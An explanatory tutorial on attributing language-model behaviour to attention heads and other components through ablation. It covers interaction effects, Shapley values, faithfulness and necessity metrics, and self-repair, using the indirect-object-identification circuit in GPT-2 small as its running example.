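# Attributing model behaviour to components when ablation effects interact

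## Components, ablations and what it means for their effects to interact

Component attribution assigns responsibility for a neural network's behaviour to particular parts of the network. In the basic experiment, which is similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, researchers disable one part, run the network again and measure how much the behaviour changes. From many such measurements they draw conclusions such as "these 26 parts perform this task". An engineer may then edit those parts, and an auditor may take their removal as evidence that an unwanted behaviour has gone.

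An ablation experiment is easy to interpret when each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. But in trained networks, the effect of disabling one component often depends on which others are active. Ablating components one at a time can then miss some that matter or count the same behaviour twice.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

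*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer architecture in a way that suits ablation. At each position in the text, the network maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

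Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions by computing a set of weights over the tokens so far and copying a transformed version of the most heavily weighted ones into the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately, through a wide row of units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

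Researchers also work with units that they extract from a model after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the activity of one of the model's layers as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and an experimenter can switch it off much like an attention head. "Component" means any part that can be disabled separately, including heads and features.

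The heads' effects on behaviour need not add up, even though their outputs add up in the residual stream. A later head computes its attention weights from the whole sum, and those weights, like the responses of neurons, are non-linear functions of it. Ablating one head can therefore change what later components do with another head's output.

### Ablation and the value function

Ablating a component means replacing its output and recomputing the rest of the network. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on a different input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected to zero because it is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. They instead averaged the output over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a head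 is passing on a name, but not which name it is.

Suppose a researcher has chosen a set N of components, a kind of ablation and a numerical measure of the behaviour. For every subset S of N, let v(S) be the measured behaviour when the components in S run normally and the other components in N are ablated. Then v(N) is the measured behaviour of the intact model, and v(∅) is the measured behaviour with every component in N ablated.

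The function v has the form of a cooperative game, which in game theory specifies the reward that each possible coalition of players would earn. The problem is to divide the total fairly among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the correspondence explicit for image classifiers, with convolutional filters as players and accuracy as the reward. They left the weights fixed because retraining after each ablation would produce a different network, and fine-tuning one for every subset would take far too much computation. The players can be much larger or smaller than a filter. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, treated the 256 expert sub-networks of the language model Mixtral 8x7B as players, while *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) sets up a game with three players inside a single attention head. All three works use the Shapley value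 to divide the total, which averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be switched on.

A full table of v for the heads of GPT-2 small would have 2^144 entries, about 2 × 10^43, so every method works from a tiny sample of them. The cheapest entries to collect lie at the two ends of the table:

- The **removal effect** of component i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the loss when i alone is ablated in the intact model.
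- The **restoration effect** of i is v({i}) − v(∅), the gain when i alone runs in the fully ablated model.

Both are special cases of the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is what i adds to a given set S of running components. If that number is the same for every S, the component does not interact with anything. For two components i and j, the pairwise interaction in context S is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

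A positive value means synergy: together the two add more than the sum of what each adds alone. A negative value means redundancy.

### Two components: AND and OR

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and a behaviour that measures 1 in the intact model and 0 when both are ablated. Three versions of this network have the same two values but differ when only one component is ablated.

| | v({A}) | v({B}) | Removal effects of A and B | Restoration effects of A and B | Interaction |
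|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 |

In the OR network, either component alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating just one therefore has an effect of 0, but ablating both destroys the behaviour completely. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither contributes to it.

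The AND network needs both components, so removing either one eliminates the whole behaviour. Each removal effect is therefore 1, and the two effects sum to 2 even though the total behaviour is only 1. The removal effects identify the right components here, but they can't be read as shares of the behaviour.

Restoration effects mislead in the opposite cases. For two components, the removal effect minus the restoration effect equals the interaction, so running both experiments measures the interaction, which neither can do alone. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) used the same two gates to argue that removal and restoration are not interchangeable. They expect AND structure where one component depends on the output of another, and OR structure where components work in parallel.

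Their example of a serial dependence is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Ablating either one breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron can mean two different experiments. In one, the experimenter pastes in the neuron's output from an intact run, and the completion returns because that output already includes the head's contribution. In the other, which the definition of v({i}) requires, the neuron runs on its actual inputs while the head stays ablated. It then receives no information about "Nobel", so the restoration effect is 0.

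### The running example: indirect object identification

Real circuits mix these patterns, and the best-studied example comes from a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) cites its single-token answers, the controlled variation in its templates, and the earlier findings available for comparison.

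A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this through 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

- **Previous-token heads** (2) copy information about the first "John" to the token just after it.
- **Duplicate-token heads** (3) link the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
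- **Induction heads** (4) produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads.
- **S-inhibition heads** (4) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from the subject, "John".
- **Name-mover heads** (3) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name-mover heads** (2) push down the logit of the name they attend to, which hurts the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging limits the cost of confident mistakes.
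- **Backup name-mover heads** (8) matter little in the intact model and take over copying when the name movers are ablated.

The set N in this work contains only attention heads. The MLP layers stay active throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are ablated. Claims about the IOI circuit therefore concern only which heads perform the task when the MLP layers are working.

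Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, at once and were surprised that the margin fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with zero ablation on their own prompts, and the margin fell by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29.

That number is surprisingly small, because in the intact model the outputs of those three heads directly add about 2.52 to the margin. When they are ablated, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

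The other ablations that Gong and colleagues ran show the OR pattern in numbers:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single removal effects | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the name movers as one component and the backups as another, with every other head running, their pairwise interaction is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, a clear redundancy. About half of the margin remains when all eleven heads are ablated, so this is not a pure OR gate.

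The name movers interact with heads outside their group, and this interaction distorts their scores. Testing only the three name movers for additivity would not reveal it, because ablating them together has almost exactly the effect that their single effects predict (top row of the table). A researcher who ran only that test might have trusted the scores.

### What "this behaviour lives in this circuit" asserts

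A circuit C is a subset of N that someone says produces the behaviour. The sentence "this behaviour lives in this circuit" bundles together three assertions, each of which needs its own measurement. One is that the circuit is enough:

faithfulness = (v(C) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅))

This is the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Another is that the model cannot do without the circuit:

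necessity = (v(N) − v(N∖C)) / (v(N) − v(∅))

Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is ablated and everything else runs. It equals faithfulness if the circuit does not interact with the rest of N. In the additive network above, the circuit {A} scores 0.6 on both. In the OR network the same circuit has faithfulness 1 and necessity 0, and in the AND network it has faithfulness 0 and necessity 1. In general, necessity minus faithfulness equals the interaction between the circuit and the rest of N, divided by the whole behaviour.

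The IOI circuit shows how large that gap can be. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablated heads by replacing their outputs with those from a matching sentence with unrelated names. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, and ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. These figures give a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61 and a necessity of 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29.

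A necessity above 1 looks like a mistake, but it follows from the interaction. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit runs. Once it is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so that ablating them as well recovers 1.08 of the margin. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads comes to about +2.5, a synergy. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

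Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. This figure and the later team's 61% can differ without either team having made an error, because they measured faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues ablated with averages and kept each head only at the token positions where it has its role in the circuit, while the later team swapped in outputs from single sentences, at all positions. Wang and colleagues also divided by v(N) alone, without subtracting v(∅). A faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, the token positions and the normalisation.

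The remaining assertion is that the circuit serves this behaviour in particular. For each behaviour k, let d(k) be the share of it that disappears when C is ablated, by the same formula as necessity. Then

specificity = d(target) − average of d(k) over the other behaviours.

Dividing each loss by the size of the corresponding behaviour puts the losses on one scale. A specificity near 0 means that ablating the circuit damages everything about equally, so high necessity is then little evidence of where the target behaviour is located. Dixit and colleagues found such a component in Mixtral. Ablating a single expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, on a mixture of arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Ablating the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. The expert contributed heavily to all three kinds of task, so an experimenter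 who tested only arithmetic could easily have concluded that it was an arithmetic expert.

Gong and colleagues provide a rougher check for the IOI heads. They measured how far an ablation shifts the model's predictions on unrelated text, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence was 0.09 when they ablated the name movers and their documented backups, and 0.24 when they ablated the name movers and eight random heads instead. The smaller shift with the documented backups is encouraging, but KL divergence and a logit margin are on different scales, so these figures cannot go into the formula. Specificity also depends on which other behaviours enter the average. For example, a circuit that handles names in general could pass a comparison with arithmetic but fail one with other tasks about names.

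## Choosing the components, the ablation, the output measure and the prompts

A researcher defines the value function v by choosing the components, what replaces an ablated component, how to measure the behaviour and which prompts to run. Each combination of choices gives a different v, and therefore a different game, so two analysts can study the same model, make no mistakes and still disagree about which components matter.

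Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which the settings also affect. Among circuits of equal size, the location still differed in 27% of pairs. The percentages may not carry over to other models and tasks.

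### Components

Coarse components, such as whole layers, are few and take little compute to test, but each one may have several functions. Finer components separate those functions but make the game much larger. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) divides one image classifier into 2,306 convolutional filters and another into 82,944 rows of weight matrices.

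The choice of components can reverse a finding. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models, first using heads and whole MLP layers as units and then using single neurons. For each prompt, they picked the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect. The circuit for a task contained the units picked on at least half of its prompts.

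| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of a single prompt's circuit that lies in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

An analyst working with heads and layers would report a stable circuit that matters no more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do, while an analyst working with neurons would report a circuit that is specific to the task but hardly recurs from prompt to prompt.

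Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. But an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity only approximately, so they added the reconstruction error back in and held it fixed to keep the intact model's output unchanged. The error therefore remains even when they ablate every feature, and in one layer it made up 53% of the variance. With features as components, v(∅) can include much of what the layer was doing.

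Splitting one component can also change the scores of the others. In the AND network from the previous section, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2, because whichever comes second brings the whole behaviour with it. Suppose an analyst now treats A as two identical halves, A1 and A2, without altering the network. The new values depend on what half of A can do:

| Behaviour with B and one half of A running | A1 | A2 | B |
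|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Three components can be switched on in six orders. In the top row, B contributes only when it comes last, which happens in two of them. In the bottom row, B contributes unless it comes first, so it contributes in four. The values in each row still sum to 1, and the identical halves of A get equal values, as the Shapley axioms require. Finer splits have larger effects. If A consists of 99 neurons and the behaviour needs them all, B's value drops to 1/100. If A and B did not interact, no split of A would change B's value.

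A circuit can also be a set of connections between components, in which case the experimenter must decide whether to ablate connections or whole components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the connections that five language models use to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They kept the connections that their search had selected for every group of words and ablated the rest, which left accuracies between 0.12 and 0.62. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracies rose to between 0.51 and 0.99, with a gain of 0.85 in the largest model.

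### Ablation

Shah and colleagues warn that "ablation is not removal". Later components still read from the place where the ablated component writes, using weights that training adapted to its usual outputs. The replacement value, whether zero or an average, may be far from those outputs. If a head writes +5 for one name and −5 for the other, its average output is 0, a value it never produces. Ablation thus shifts the network's activity off-distribution, into ranges rare or absent in normal operation, and an attribution score measures the response to that shift.

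Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the arrival of misleading information, such as a signal for a different name or a combination of signals that the model never met in training. They argue that a component's importance should reflect deletion alone. The common replacements differ in how much spoofing they risk:

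| Replacement | What later components receive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Also deletes information that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The average output over a set of prompts | May match no real output |
| Resampled | The output on a random other prompt | Can carry specific wrong information |
| Matched prompt | The output on a prompt that differs only in the relevant detail | Needs hand-made pairs, and still reveals what the pair has in common |
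| Optimised | The constant that best preserves the intact model's predictions | Needs training, and depends on what else is ablated |

Li and Janson proposed the optimised constant, which they find by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. On average, no replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than the best constant, because a random replacement is just a mixture of constants. On the IOI task, for the median component, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage done by zero ablation, 18% of that done by resampling and 33% of that done by mean ablation. By this account, most of the damage measured by the older methods comes from spoofing.

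Optimal ablation is awkward to use in a game, however, because the best constants change with the set of ablated components. An analyst must either retrain the constants for every S, which takes a great deal of compute, or accept constants that are optimal for only one S.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's score can depend heavily on the method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%, and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the procedure. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating connections at specific positions, the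 procedure closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

Miller and colleagues also explain why there may be no single correct score, using a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program was compiled into its weights. At each position, this model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Resampling swaps this information for an identical copy, so the model keeps working. Zero ablation removes the information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. The paper draws the same distinction for IOI, where zero ablation tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only how it picks the right one.

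In later work, the choice of ablation had a large effect in some experiments and a small one in others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, found by swapping in outputs from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits scored 0.00 and a third still scored 0.92. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one alone, to see whether the known backup heads ranked highest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. By contrast, Li and Subramani found that the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers.

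Small effects are harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words. Connections found for only one group of words helped that group slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage was statistically significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, and it almost vanished under zero ablation. They attribute the advantage to the resampling. The evidence for this is mixed, since zero ablation left the three largest models barely able to do the task, and in those models the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation than under resampling, at about 0.05 to 0.07.

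### The output measure

Common measures of a behaviour include the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, the loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) and accuracy. All of these except the logit difference can create interactions between components whose effects on the logits add exactly.

Suppose A and B each add 3 to the correct name's margin over another name, and the margin is −4 with both ablated. If these are the only two possible outputs, a margin of m gives the correct name a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m).

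| Measure | Both ablated | One running | Both running | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | +0.361 |
| Minus the loss | −4.018 | −1.313 | −0.127 | −1.519 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The same two components look independent by logit difference, redundant by loss and like a perfect AND gate by accuracy. The result also depends on the margin with both ablated. If it is −1 instead of −4, either component alone is enough for the right answer, and they look like a perfect OR gate by accuracy. The interaction in probability becomes −0.50, because the first component already raises the probability to 0.88, leaving little room for the second to raise it further. This flattening near a limit is called saturation.

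Logit difference is usually the best default for studying interactions, because it stays closest to the scale on which components add their outputs. But it ignores every token except the two it compares. If an ablation makes the model prefer "the" to both names, the difference between the names' logits may not change, whereas KL divergence from the intact model's predictions would. For their image classifiers, Shah and colleagues subtract the highest incorrect logit from the correct one. This measure covers all the wrong answers, but it can introduce interactions of its own when an ablation changes which wrong answer has the highest logit.

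In Mahale's experiment, the evaluation metric influenced the final statement more than any other setting. Fixing it reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%, while fixing the ablation method reduced it only to 70%. But two of the four metrics resemble necessity and faithfulness, so part of this influence comes from the kind of test, not the output measure.

A game can be defined without reference to the model's behaviour. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats attention heads as the players and defines the value of a group as the joint entropy, or unpredictability, of the positions to which its heads attend most. The calculation involves no ablation and no model output. A head that always attends to the same position has a value of 0 on its own, however much the model relies on it. The Shapley values of this game describe the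 variety of attention patterns.

Bouchaffra's formula for the interaction score of two heads has the wrong sign. The Möbius coefficient is their joint entropy minus their two separate entropies, which is negative when their patterns overlap. The formula makes it positive, so overlap with other heads raises a head's score when it should lower it. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, nearly all pairs score about 6.215, the natural logarithm of the number of examples (500) and the highest score possible. Bouchaffra interprets these scores as high redundancy, but heads with unrelated patterns would get the same score if every example produced a different pattern in each head.

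The head scores had some practical value. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, whereas removing heads at random raised it to about 38.

### The prompts

An analyst can define a game for a single prompt or average v over many prompts. Shapley values and pairwise interactions are weighted sums of entries of v, so in the averaged game they equal the averages of their single-prompt values.

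Averaging over prompts can hide how the model works on individual prompts. If A alone produces the behaviour on half of the prompts and B alone on the other half, the averaged game is the same as if each supplied half of the behaviour on every prompt. A component that raises the margin by 2 on some prompts and lowers it by 2 on equally many others gets a score of 0.

Li and Subramani found a likely case in the IOI task. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half of the prompts, yet ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each prompt's own set was several times larger and accuracy is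 less sensitive than log-probability.

The average of a ratio such as faithfulness depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has margins of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has margins of 3 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 98%, while averaging the two ratios, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues saw this effect in the IOI circuit, where some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such extreme scores often come from the definition of the measure rather than a defect in the circuit.

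More seriously, the same work found that the selected circuit itself changes when researchers use a new batch of similar prompts or rephrase the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an extreme example from a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. When the researchers combined scores by median instead of sum and also changed the ablation method, under 9% of the connections found in either the new circuit or the typical one were in both.

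The prompts also affect the ablation, since they supply the averages and resampled outputs. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. How an experimenter pairs prompts can also change the interactions, as the next section explains.

### What to fix and record

Before computing any score, an analyst should fix and write down:

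- **Components:** the full set N, whether the ablations act on components or connections, and everything that keeps running throughout, such as MLP layers or autoencoder errors.
- **Ablation:** the replacement value, the prompts it comes from and how many there are, the token positions, and whether any optimised constants are retrained for each S.
- **Output measure:** the exact formula, the tokens it compares, and the rule for normalising scores.
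- **Prompts:** the templates, the number of prompts and how they were sampled, whether the game is for single prompts or an average, and the order of averaging and dividing.
- **Exclusions:** the rule for discarding prompts, failed runs or settings that yield no circuit.

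## Finding out whether ablation effects interact, and why they do

After fixing the components, the ablation, the output measure and the prompts, an analyst can test for interactions by comparing each component's removal effect, measured in the intact model, with its restoration effect, measured in the ablated one. If the two differ, the component's effect depends on which other components are ablated. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this test takes 290 runs per prompt pair: two for each head, one of the intact model and one with every head ablated. Ablating every pair of heads would take 10,296 runs.

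### Removal equals restoration plus interaction

In the AND and OR networks, the gap between the two effects equalled the interaction between A and B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived the same relation for a single component and the rest of a transformer. They start from an original prompt and a corrupted one, such as the same IOI sentence with unrelated names. A component M adds its output to the residual stream. Everything else in the stream at that point has bypassed M and comes from the starting encoding, earlier layers or other heads in the same layer.

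M and its bypass, B, can then serve as the two players of a game. A running player has its value from the original prompt, an ablated player has its value from the corrupted prompt, and all later layers recompute. The definitions give

removal effect = v({M, B}) − v({B})

restoration effect = v({M}) − v(∅)

and therefore

removal effect − restoration effect = v({M, B}) − v({M}) − v({B}) + v(∅) = interaction.

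The paper takes its terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it. The removal effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE), the restoration effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction is INT, so NIE = PIE + INT. A positive INT means synergy and a negative INT means redundancy. Many interpretability papers call the removal experiment noising and the restoration experiment denoising.

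This restoration effect is not quite the same as v({i}) − v(∅) in a game among all the heads. M's pasted-in output includes what earlier heads contributed, as in the first version of the "Nobel Peace" experiment. The outputs of later heads can also still change in response to M, whereas in the game those heads would stay ablated. Anyone who plans to compute scores from v should therefore check which of the two experiments the software runs.

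### What makes the interaction large or small

Let h be M's output and r the bypass, with h′ and r′ for their values on the corrupted prompt. The later layers receive only the sum of the two, and some function Ψ describes how they turn that sum into the measured behaviour. The interaction is

Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r + h′) + Ψ(r′ + h′).

The four terms cancel if Ψ is a straight line, but generally not if it curves. For example, if Ψ(z) = z² and both h and r go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the original, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, although neither player has affected the other. The interaction arises downstream, where the network processes their sum. The residual stream bypasses every component, so choosing different components does not remove the problem.

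Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction equals

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′ are the two displacements, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ over the region that the four runs span. The interaction therefore cannot exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. In the example, this is 1 × 1 × 2.

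The formula explains why the pairing of prompts matters so much. If the corrupted prompt barely changes the network's activity, both displacements are small and so is the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by removal effect and again by restoration effect, then computed the correlation between the rankings:

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
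| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year in a date range | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names are unrelated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | All names are unrelated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year in a date range | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

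It hardly matters which effect an analyst reports when the correlation between the two rankings is 0.996, but at 0.10 the rankings are almost unrelated. Similar wording is only a rough guide, since the date-range prompts also differ in just one number.

Choosing very similar prompts can shrink the interaction by leaving part of the mechanism untested, which can hide components. This happens when the two names in an IOI sentence are swapped, because the corrupted prompt still repeats a name and so leaves much of the repetition signal intact. The removal ranking then puts all four induction heads outside the top 26, whereas one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

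Interactions are also rare in many models that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the model's true circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass usually have separate effects that add. A method may therefore recover the right circuit in compiled models without ever having been tested on the interactions that make trained models difficult.

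### The test applied to the IOI heads

Six heads from the IOI circuit show how much the two effects can differ. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Restoration effect (rank) | Interaction | Removal effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
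| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 raises the margin more than restoring any other head, yet removing it from the intact model lowers the margin by only 0.294. Ablating L9H6 actually raises the margin. A search that kept the heads with the largest removal effects would therefore place L9H6 among the most harmful heads in the model, even though it is one of the three that write the answer.

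The S-inhibition and induction heads have the opposite problem. Their signal steers the name movers towards "Mary", but the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names, so there is no "Mary" to copy and restoring the signal has no effect. Of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, the restoration ranking keeps only L5H5 in its top 26. The removal ranking includes all nine, but it doesn't recover the circuit by itself either.

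These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean. Synergy on some prompts can cancel redundancy on others, so it helps to compute the gap for each prompt before averaging.

Interactions can also cancel within a prompt, because a component's gap combines all its interactions with the rest of the model. Ablating the backup head L11H2 raises the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated, so its interaction with them is about −0.60, yet its average gap is only 0.002. L10H10's gap of −0.368 indicates that it is redundant with something. Its label suggests the name movers, but its effect is about the same whether or not they are ablated. A clear gap is thus good evidence of an interaction, but it does not show what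 the component interacts with, and a gap of zero does not rule interactions out.

### From single components to groups

Finding the partners requires joint ablations. The loss from ablating two components together is the sum of their removal effects minus their interaction. For a larger group C, the same reasoning gives

v(N) − v(N∖C) = sum of removal effects − sum of pairwise interactions + sum of three-way interactions − …

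Each interaction here is measured with all components outside the pair or triple running. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the terms beyond the single effects as xINT and choose their signs so that all the terms are added. For a pair, xINT is therefore the interaction with its sign reversed, so a positive value means redundancy. The same paper also uses INT, for which a positive value means synergy. The figures below follow the definition of pairwise interaction used for A and B, so a positive value always means synergy.

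For example, on the date-range task in GPT-2 small, ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891, so the two layers are redundant, with an interaction of −0.216. Layers 2 and 3 are also redundant, with an interaction of −0.134. An earlier study had described layer 3 as relying on layer 2, but a purely serial dependence would have produced synergy.

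In the IOI circuit, the serial dependencies do appear as synergy. Each of the four S-inhibition heads interacts positively with each of the nine heads that supply its signal, and the 36 interaction values range from 0.004 to 0.503.

The S-inhibition heads interact negatively with the two negative name movers. For example, the negative name mover L10H7 lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model and by 0.62 once the S-inhibition head L8H6 is ablated, so the interaction is −1.25 − (−0.62) = −0.63. Much of L10H7's negative effect comes from acting on a signal that L8H6 helps to produce. Calling this "redundancy" would be misleading, because the two heads do not duplicate each other's function. When a component has a negative effect, the sign of an interaction has to be interpreted together with the effects themselves.

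The same formula, applied to the 26 circuit heads and the other 118 as the two groups, accounts for the earlier finding that ablating the circuit reduces performance more than ablating every head. That finding held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it isn't due to a few extreme prompts. Later sections cover how to divide such totals among pairs and larger groups, and how to search for backups without trying every combination.

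### Why later components compensate

Synergy is easy to explain when one component depends on another's output. Redundancy is harder to explain, because nobody ablates a language model's heads in normal use, so backup components would seem to have no benefit. Wang and colleagues suspected that redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so favours networks that still work when any one unit is missing.

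McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that a model can compensate for an ablated layer even if it was trained without dropout. Using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, they compared the effect of ablating each layer with the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the most likely token when nothing else changes. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since ablation could also break later layers that relied on the missing output.

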